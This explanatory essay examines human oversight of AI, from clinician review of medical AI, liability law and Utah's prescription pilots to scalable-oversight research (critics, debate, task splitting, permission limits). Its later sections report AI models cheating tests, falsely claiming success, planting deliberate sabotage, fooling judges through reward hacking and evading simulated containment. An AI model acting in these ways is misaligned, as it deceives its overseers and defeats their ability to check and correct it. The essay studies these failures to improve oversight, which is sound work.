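In an October 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Parsons and Rodman accept that AI can match or beat physicians at some kinds of diagnosis. They argue that choosing a treatment is different, because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and that has no single correct answer. Guidelines rest on trials whose participants often differ from the patient being treated, so good physicians often depart from the guidelines. Someone must answer for each departure, and in their view an AI can't because it has nothing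 to lose. Parsons and Rodman also claim that clinicians weigh options differently when they will answer for the result and expect to see the patient again.

That claim is plausible, but the effect could be good or bad. A physician who fears a lawsuit may order a biopsy that the patient doesn't need. Physicians also have less at stake than it seems, because malpractice insurers usually pay the damages, though a lawsuit still takes up a physician's time, harms their reputation and causes considerable distress.

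According to UVA Research News, Parsons and Rodman think that clinicians truly own a decision only if they have thought it through themselves and stand to lose something if it goes wrong. A physician who quickly clears a queue of AI recommendations hasn't thought them through. Their argument therefore supports having physicians choose treatments with patients, but gives little support to routine sign-off. It also has little bearing on whether a nodule is cancerous, since that doesn't depend on anyone's goals.

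### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology and the company behind it, as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which many people blamed the operators. A light on the control panel had led the operators to think a valve was closed when it was stuck open, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

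Toro-Tobon and colleagues similarly complain that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Medical Economics reports that a group of researchers calls the physician's position "no-win" because physicians are fully accountable for tools they may not fully understand.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest this worry is realistic. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a Brown University study in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to accept every flag, including the false ones, which would lower both the false override rate and the catch rate.

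Two things reduced the blame. When jurors learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, only 48.8% sided with the patient. In a second study, about 75% sided against a radiologist who looked at the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% for one who had already examined it without the AI. However, reading every scan twice takes time. People who read a summary of a case also may not behave like a real jury.

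Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks the damage goes beyond unfair blame. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight those policies expect of them. Green also argued that the policies make flawed systems look legitimate, because an agency can point to the person in the loop whenever anyone objects. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they use the algorithm.

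Reviewers' poor record at catching errors supports Green's test, which requires institutions that rely on human review to show that it works. But Green is concerned with bad algorithms, and this dispute is about AI that outperforms professionals. Requiring review of such AI doesn't hide a bad system, but it can still hide who is responsible for the remaining errors. Green's test would also apply to AI used alone, so a hospital that dropped review would have to show that the AI works without it.

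A reviewer can fairly be blamed for a mistake only if they had enough time, information, competence and authority to prevent it. An endocrinologist who spends five minutes on each nodule can review 96 in an eight-hour day, so if the hospital sends 300, the hospital is responsible for most of the errors that are missed. The endocrinologist also needs the scan and the patient's record as well as the AI's answer, skills kept up through practice, and the power to reject the AI's answer without penalty.

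Even a reviewer with all of these will miss some errors. A fair standard would be whether a competent colleague with the same workload would have noticed the error in question. Hospitals that plant known errors among the AI's outputs could help answer that by showing how often their reviewers catch similar errors.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, creditworthiness assessments and many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve each output, so a human on the loop can satisfy it. The exception is some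 uses of remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment published in July postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review notes that these products include medical devices.

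The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that has applied since 2018, comes closer to a right of appeal. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A bank therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the score implies.

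Some US states require a clinician to make any decision to refuse care. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change treatment on grounds of medical necessity. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials personally and to use independent judgment. Neither law requires this for approvals. Refusals are a good place to put a reviewer, because someone who can only turn a refusal into an approval may waste the insurer's money but can't wrongly deny anyone treatment.

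American lawyers have a stricter duty. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the claims. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, one lawyer used ChatGPT for research and a colleague signed the filing, which cited court decisions that did not exist. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using AI for assistance was not improper in itself, but lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

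The fine was fair by the standard above, since both lawyors had the time and the competence to look the cases up. Checking a citation also differs from reading a scan because the right answer is in a database, and a lawyer who searches carefully will almost never mistake a real case for an invented one. Since the false override rate is close to zero, a duty to check every citation is useful however rarely the AI invents one, as long as checking takes little time. Judging whether an argument is the best one available is much more like diagnosis, and Rule 11 gives lawyers a great deal of discretion over that.

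Most of these laws leave open how thorough a review has to be. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tried to settle this in a draft law it published on 24 November 2026. As Nonalgorithmic explains, "meaningful review" would mean that a licensed clinician evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect. The definition would exclude checking a sample, checking afterwards, confirming that a form is complete, and letting outputs take effect unless the clinician stops them. The draft comes closer than the AI Act to meeting the conditions for fair blame.

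| What a reviewer needs | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Utah's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Not named, though organisations must give overseers "necessary support" | Review doesn't count if the clinician has too many outputs or too little time |
| Information | Must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Review doesn't count if the clinician has too little information to judge the output |
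| Competence | Necessary competence and training | A licensed provider |
| Authority | Power to disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system | Power to change or reject the output before it reaches the patient |

The draft also presumes that a clinician who acted on a wrong output met the standard of care if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital that chose the system or the developer that built it, so liability would move towards them, as Elish would presumably want. However, it does not cover clinicians who reject a correct output, so it could add to the pressure to accept whatever the AI recommends.

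### Licensing the AI

Wachter and Emanuel disagree about how much physicians add to AI, but with the health economist Alon Bergman they have proposed a way to govern AI that works without physicians. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in JAMA in spring 2026, covers AI agents that make care decisions with no clinician reviewing each case.

Bergman explained the steps to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute. An AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialist exams. It would then work under supervision in a particular clinic, much as a resident does, while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a licence, renewable every year or two, for a limited range of tasks in that setting. Congress would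 create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, to run the system. The clinic or hospital would have to test the AI on its own patients, monitor it and report harm.

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) raised the idea of licensing AI while Congress was considering a bill to let it prescribe without human sign-off. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states, also relies on licences and warns regulators against protecting the economic interests of human clinicians.

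The exams would probably be the least useful part of such a scheme, since language models do very well on written questions. The supervised period would reveal more, but only about common errors, because even the Kenyan trial was far too small to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions.

Suspending a model's licence would also disrupt care for more patients than suspending a physician's. When a medical board suspends one physician, that physician's patients can see other doctors nearby. If a regulator suspended a model used in 500 rural clinics, many patients might have nobody to see the next morning, and the regulator might hesitate for that reason. The clinics would need a second system or some physicians in reserve.

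### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah has gone furthest in testing an alternative to sign-off. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, at $4 per renewal. The system can't start a new treatment or renew controlled drugs. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewals go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI then works by itself and calls a clinician when its own rules require it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the later phases differently, with physicians checking 10% of cases and then a random sample.

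Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, so the results are for an AI with a human in the loop. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. One or the other approved 97% of the recommended renewals. When the AI declined to renew and passed the request to a clinician, physicians thought it had been too cautious 31% of the time.

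These figures reflect the reviewers' judgment as well as the AI's. Out of every 1,000 renewals that the AI recommended, the first physician would have held up about 90, and a second physician would have approved about 60 of those. If one physician could block a renewal alone, those 60 would be delayed even though a colleague would have approved them, and a patient without blood pressure tablets can come to harm while waiting. The second physician's opinion doesn't prove who was right, and all of these physicians worked for Doctronic.

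The safety record is too short to settle much. After about three months, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents and no robust evidence of benefit, while outside testers who attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities. Nonalgorithmic, using data that journalists obtained, reports that the AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests by the end of September. Even if none of those patients was harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about one in 200 renewals, at 95% confidence. Physicians were also checking the renewals, so there is little evidence yet of how safe the AI is on its own.

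The trial also shows how a state can leave gaps in accountability when it sets up a programme in a hurry. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press that none of the five AI specialists on the board overseeing the programme was a doctor. The state has since set up a joint working group with the licensing board.

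A later Utah pilot goes beyond renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that prescribes acne creams to new patients. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician looks over the cases daily. After that, the physician checks only a weekly sample. Only the first stage would count as meaningful review under Utah's own draft. The law professor Sara Gerke warns that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, which leaves open whether such a system needs approval as a medical device.

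### Liability and insurance

A licence or pilot agreement decides who may act, but it doesn't compensate anyone. Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). That removes one way to hold a prescriber accountable and makes malpractice claims more important. The draft law would bar such agreements from waiving malpractice liability. If an AI acts before a clinician reviews its output, the draft would treat whoever controls the system as a healthcare provider, including the developer and anyone else who can in practice configure it or switch it off. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them.

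Europe is moving in a similar direction through product liability law. A revised directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for harm from a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They still have to show that the software was defective, which is hard because even a very good AI is sometimes wrong.

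Liability is worth little if the company can't pay. Utah already asks applicants for an insurance policy, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. Insurance would also put a price on safety. If the average claim is $500,000, a company that charges $4 per renewal can cover its claims only if no more than one renewal in 125,000 leads to a claim, even if it has no other costs. An insurer can't estimate a rate that low from a few hundred renewals, so early premiums would be partly guesswork and probably high.

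Insurance works best for large harms that patients notice. A patient whose slightly wrong dose leaves them tired for a year is unlikely to sue, and may never connect the tiredness with the AI. The organisation still has to look for such errors itself, and a regulator may have to require this.

### A slightly worse decision that someone answers for

The strongest accountability argument for human review must hold even when review does harm. Suppose an AI misreads 1% of 10,000 thyroid nodules, and an endocrinologist who reviews and signs off on every reading catches 40% of the AI's errors but wrongly changes 1% of its correct readings. Review fixes 40 readings and makes 99 correct ones wrong, so 59 more patients get a wrong result. The benefit is that all 10,000 patients have a named physician who must answer for the reading.

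Emanuel would refuse this exchange, and so would anyone who judges medicine by its results. I think most people who care more about each patient's grounds for complaint than about overall results would refuse it too, because a patient whose cancer the endocrinologist dismissed after the AI had found it has a far stronger complaint than a patient who received a correct result that nobody signed.

A patient might reasonably accept an extra risk of about one in 170 to have a physician who knows her case, particularly if the likely mistake is an unnecessary biopsy and not a missed cancer. Someone else might doubt the 1% figure, which may come from the developer's own tests or from another hospital, and want a person there in case it is wrong. That is sensible while the evidence is thin, but it is an argument about accuracy, and it weakens as the hospital audits more cases. Shifting blame to the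 endocrinologist is a bad reason for a hospital to accept the extra risk.

The exchange looks better where people disagree about what a right answer would be. A defendant facing prison can reasonably demand that a judge decide the sentence and defend it in public, even if software would be more consistent, because a sentence exercises power over the defendant as well as making a prediction. Parsons and Rodman's argument about treatment is partly persuasive for the same reason. If an 80-year-old with a slow-growing cancer would rather avoid surgery, an accuracy score that marks surgery as correct shouldn't count against a physician who agrees with the patient. But the patient can refuse surgery even if the physician can't veto the AI.

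For the nodules, the hospital can avoid most of the loss by offering a physician's review to anyone who asks. If 2% of patients ask, and their readings are no more likely than others to be wrong, the endocrinologist adds about one error overall instead of 59. The hospital would still have to answer for the other 9,800 readings. It would need someone to explain them, insurance to pay for mistakes, and regular audits to find the mistakes patients can't see. It should also tell patients who are considering a review how often one makes the result worse.

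## Human oversight of AI that is more capable than its overseers

A hospital auditing an AI tool that reads thyroid scans only has to look for mistakes, but overseers of AI agents also have to judge what the agents are trying to achieve. Agents pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions along the way. Developers train them partly by rewarding outputs that people or other models approve of. An agent trained this way may learn to do what its developers want or only to win approval, and the two can look the same in every case anyone has checked.

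In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) similarly distinguishes nature, which can be hard to understand but doesn't try to deceive the scientist, from intelligent agents, which may deceive each other. The thyroid tool's errors aren't attempts to deceive either. They are more common where an image is blurred or a nodule is unusual, and they would occur in the same places if nobody were checking. An AI pursuing a different outcome from the one its overseers wanted could make errors where they would help produce that outcome.

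Even an AI with no hidden aim can make errors that reviewers tend to miss. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that an AI trained on people's approval learns to avoid the errors people notice, so most of the remaining errors are ones they miss. Some recent behaviour already goes beyond honest error. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. Newer models have since replaced both. Bowkis and colleagues consider many current errors fairly easy to catch, but they expect errors to become harder to catch as AI takes on work that is harder to verify.

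### Rare, severe and deliberate errors

Emanuel's argument against correcting an AI that is right 99.9% of the time treats its errors as accidents. To allow for deliberate ones, the formula for the net effect of review needs a third term:

e·c − (1 − e)·f + k·d·s

Here d is the share of outputs that contain a severe, deliberate error, s is the share of those errors that the reviewer stops, and k is the number of ordinary errors that would do as much harm as one severe, deliberate error.

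Suppose an agent makes 100,000 changes to a hospital's software. Ordinary faults affect 1% of the changes, and a reviewer fixes 40% of those but spoils 1% of the sound changes. Review then removes 400 faults and adds 990, a net increase of 590. Now suppose that one of the changes is sabotage that would do as much harm as 10,000 ordinary faults. If the reviewer has a 40% chance of stopping it, review prevents harm equal to 4,000 faults on average, far more than the harm from the 590 extra faults. Review is worthwhile only if that chance is above 5.9%. At 2%, it prevents harm equal to only 200 faults on average.

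The agent is right about 99% of the time in both cases, so its average accuracy isn't enough to decide whether to review its work. The reviewer's record of catching ordinary faults isn't enough either, because a deliberate error may be much harder to spot.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it would be for a thyroid tool. If 100,000 outputs contain no deliberate error, the true rate is below about 3 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, but only if the AI keeps behaving as it did in those cases. An AI could have the same record and still act against its overseers once the stakes were high enough.

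Review is therefore most valuable when it raises s, and people who understand the work less well than the AI will need help to raise it. Researchers call methods of providing this help scalable oversight. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets the ambitious standard that a person should judge an AI's output as well as they could if they understood all the AI's reasons for producing it.

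### When checking is easier than doing

Finding the two large prime numbers whose product is a given number can take a computer years, but anyone with a calculator program can check the answer in a moment by multiplying the two primes. A person can oversee a far more capable AI on such a task because the check is short and doesn't depend on trusting the AI.

Machine-checked proofs extend this to much harder work. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks whether every step follows from the rules. If the program accepts the proof, nobody has to understand it, even if it runs to thousands of pages. The author's aims don't matter either, because the program rejects any invalid step.

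People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose a hospital asks an AI for a program that sorts appointments by date, with a proof that the resulting list is always in order. A program that deletes every appointment and returns an empty list satisfies that statement. The hospital also has to require that the list contains exactly the original appointments.

The definitions behind a statement can be misleading too. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...), so a familiar-looking formula may mean something unexpected. The reader must also check that the proof doesn't rely on an extra, unproved assumption. These checks are much less work than following the proof, but they still take an expert, and if the expert misses a problem, the proof is useless even if every step is valid.

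*FormalJudge* (2026) applies part of this idea to AI agents. A language model extracts simple facts from the record of what an agent did, and a logic program checks whether those facts break a rule. With this method, a judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) accurately detected deception by agents with 72 billion. Larger agents were better at misleading ordinary AI judges because they produced more convincing fake files and more coherent false reasoning. But if the language model extracts a false fact from a fake file, the logic program can't correct it, and the verdict could still be wrong.

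Most advice has no comparable check. If a company asks an AI whether to buy a competitor, its directors can check the arithmetic and the sources, but not the judgment that the two firms will work well together. The result may take years to appear, good advice can turn out badly, and the company never learns what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Much advice is easy to produce and hard to verify, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that human oversight has the most trouble keeping up with work of that kind.

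Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about an AI's advice on whether the next AI is safe. Science often recovers from bad judgment because later experiments expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But if developers wrongly conclude that an AI is safe, the first clear evidence of their mistake may be the harm it does after release.

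### AI critics

A critic is a model that points out possible flaws in another model's answer, so that a person can check those flaws instead of searching the whole answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained early critics at OpenAI to help people evaluate AI-written code.

OpenAI later built a critic for everyday use, which could search all of a project's code and run it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that the critic commented on 36% of the code changes written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent. Of those comments, 46% led to code changes, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. With a small fraction of the computing used to write the code, the critic found a large share of the serious faults that people had already confirmed.

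That test can't measure how many faults both the critic and the people missed. The critic also found a smaller share of the known faults in AI-written code than in human-written code, which is worrying because the same underlying model wrote and reviewed the AI-written code. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. They chose to let the critic miss some faults to reduce false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that is often wrong. That trade-off makes sense for ordinary bugs, but a critic looking for rare sabotage should probably accept more false alarms.

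A critic helps a judge only if it provides information the judge lacks. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judgments in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and judges checked the answers less often after receiving a critique. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so a single critique provided most of the improvement with less computation.

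People can also judge critiques written by AI. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave graduates 64 hard mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. The graduates answered 44% correctly by themselves, and an AI answered 63%. Graduates who compared two of the AI's answers were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw two AI critiques of the answers were right 70%. Adding critiques of the critiques lowered this to 66%. The best result beats the AI alone by only four or five questions, so it is weak evidence of complementarity. The results suggest that people can usefully judge work they couldn't have done, and that adding layers of criticism soon stops helping.

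### Debate before a judge

In debate, a method proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposing answers and respond to each other's arguments, and a less capable judge picks a winner. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) describes the hope that each debater's best strategy will be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. That would follow if a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

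*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on members of the public. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a comparison group, where a single AI argued for one answer and replied to questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

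The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The percentages imply a debate group of only about 90 people, so their final accuracy was not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. They also started below 50%, so some would probably have moved towards the right answer just by guessing again. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for confident voters, raised accuracy to 65.3%. When other AI models acted as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

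Developers could also use debate while training a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini model was trained to solve mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker Gemini model that judged its solutions. Without debate, the solver increasingly learned to persuade the judge, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned more when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without debate.

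The critic could exploit the judge too. Before the researchers limited the length of its objections, it won on almost all problems by writing long ones that impressed the judge. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. Their test also used problems with known answers, so it doesn't show that debate would work for advice.

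### Splitting a task into checkable parts

Another method divides a question that nobody can judge as a whole into smaller ones that people can judge. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* cites an early success from 2021, in which researchers trained an AI to summarise books by building up from summaries of short passages. A person could check one step without reading the whole book.

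*FineVerify* (2026) takes questions that an AI answers by searching the web and splits them into requirements that the AI checks separately, such as whether a novelist was born in Chile, trained as a doctor and won a certain prize. People who reviewed a sample of GPT-5-mini's checks agreed with 114 of 118. But wrong answers passed 43% of GPT-5-mini's checks and 81% of Gemini 3 Flash's. A wrong answer can meet most of the requirements, so a human overseer has to look for the one that fails rather than count how many pass.

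Splitting a task into parts can also require too many checks. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that the number of checks grows exponentially with the number of levels. Splitting the task into ten parts, and each part into ten more, produces a million questions after six levels. Debate can reduce the work if an opposing AI identifies the part it disputes at each level, because the judge then follows one path of six steps.

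This shortcut fails if the opponent can't find the faulty part. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. A debater splits a question into parts so that exactly one part's answer is wrong, and neither side can feasibly work out which. An honest debater may know that the argument is wrong without being able to show where, just as a quick test can show that a large number has smaller factors although nobody knows how to find them. The paper proposes that the second debater estimate how likely each answer is to be right, but the support for this solution is theoretical.

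Even if every part is right, people may combine the parts badly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting an answer only if it passes several checks, each with a known limit on how often it passes a false claim. If that limit is 10%, three independent checks will all pass a false claim at most once in 1,000 times. If the checks miss the same errors, the rate could be as high as once in ten. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem in AI safety research, because the AI systems producing the evidence share training data and methods. Splitting the work into parts can also make people more passive. In Shi and colleagues' study, it made raters less likely to correct the AI's errors.

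### How oversight changes with the capability gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games, in which the overseer tried to judge a debate, find a fault hidden in code, identify a liar or stop a simulated AI from escaping. The researchers rated the models' general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the points.

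They then calculated the chance of success for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. More links make each gap smaller, but every link has to hold. Five links that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time. With the best number of links and a total gap of 400 points, the calculated success rates were:

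| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Identifying a liar | 13.5% |
| Finding a fault hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated escape | 9.4% |

The rates fell further for stronger systems. Even the rate for debate is poor, since a judge could pick the right side half the time by tossing a coin. The models are now old and the games are simplified, so the rates do not predict how well oversight would work in a real laboratory. The differences between games are more informative. In debate, greater ability helped the judge but not the debaters, while in the code game it helped the attacker more than the overseer. Developers may therefore be able to choose forms of oversight that improve as AI does.

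Other factors may matter more than the size of the capability gap between an AI and its overseer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models against judges of different quality and found that judges who were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less deeply. With only 12 combinations of model and judge, Wang couldn't separate this from the effect of the gap. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on a multiple-choice knowledge test, a different model of the same size checked answers as well as a much stronger one. On open-ended factual questions, the stronger checker did better, presumably because it knew more of the answers. These studies all tested AI judges, and none shows how large a gap a well-equipped person could manage.

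### Overseeing the system instead of each output

An AI agent may take thousands of actions a day, so a person who had to approve each one would either slow the agent down or approve actions without properly checking them. People have other ways to keep authority over a system, and the evidence against reviewing every case applies more to some of them than to others.

| What people do | When they act | Which evidence against per-case review applies |
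|---|---|---|
| Approve each output | Before it takes effect | All of it |
| Set goals | Before the AI starts | None directly |
| Limit permissions | Before the AI starts | None, if the limits hold without anyone's approval |
| Audit a sample | After the AI acts | Missed errors, but not false overrides |
| Stop the system | When something seems wrong | Inattention and lost skill |

A person who is less accurate than the AI can set its goals without lowering accuracy, because setting goals doesn't involve correcting the AI's answers. But people may ask for something other than what they want, which is also a weakness of formal statements. Even when a goal is clear, the AI may not have adopted it, so overseers also need some of the other powers.

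Limits on permissions work even if nobody notices an error. An agent that has no access to patients' records can't leak them, whatever its aims. Such limits can also replace much of the need for human approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. The agent took 9,280 of them inside a restricted area, where it needed no approval. A second AI reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven, and the agent found a safer way to continue after four of those. A person had to decide only three times, compared with 720 if people had approved every action outside the area.

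Asking people 720 times might not have been safer, because some users had grown tired of the requests and turned the limits off or approved whole classes of commands in advance. But the AI reviewer missed about one in ten test cases in which an agent overstepped, for example by doing something irreversible. OpenAI also warns that the reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Permissions also cannot help when the danger lies in the advice itself, such as a wrong safety assessment that a developer acts on.

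Auditors can't make a correct output wrong if they only report what they find. But they can miss errors, and they need critics or other help when the work is too hard for them to judge. Audits are much better at measuring common errors than at finding a single disastrous one. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 software changes and one of them is sabotage. If auditors check 1% of the changes at random and recognise sabotage 40% of the time, they have a 0.4% chance of finding it. They can improve those odds by checking the changes that could do the most harm, but they still need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

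People don't always take to this role. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people asked to oversee an AI that graded students' tests began by regrading every test. They later decided to focus on important cases, such as students who had failed because the AI gave them too few points. An organisation also has to use its powers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight achieved, because cost or negligence can leave good tools and qualified staff unused.

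False overrides matter least for the power to stop a system, because people rarely use it and a mistaken stop usually causes delay rather than a wrong answer. Suppose a needless stop loses a day's work and a justified one prevents harm equal to 1,000 days' work. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of serious trouble is above about one in 1,000, so the overseer needs only a reasonable suspicion, not enough understanding of the AI's work to correct it.

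However, someone has to notice a reason for suspicion, and most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not. Automatic alarms and regular audits are therefore a better way to decide when to stop a system than having one person watch a screen. The organisation also needs practised staff or a second system ready to take over, because the more disruption a stoppage would cause, the stronger the evidence people will want before ordering one.
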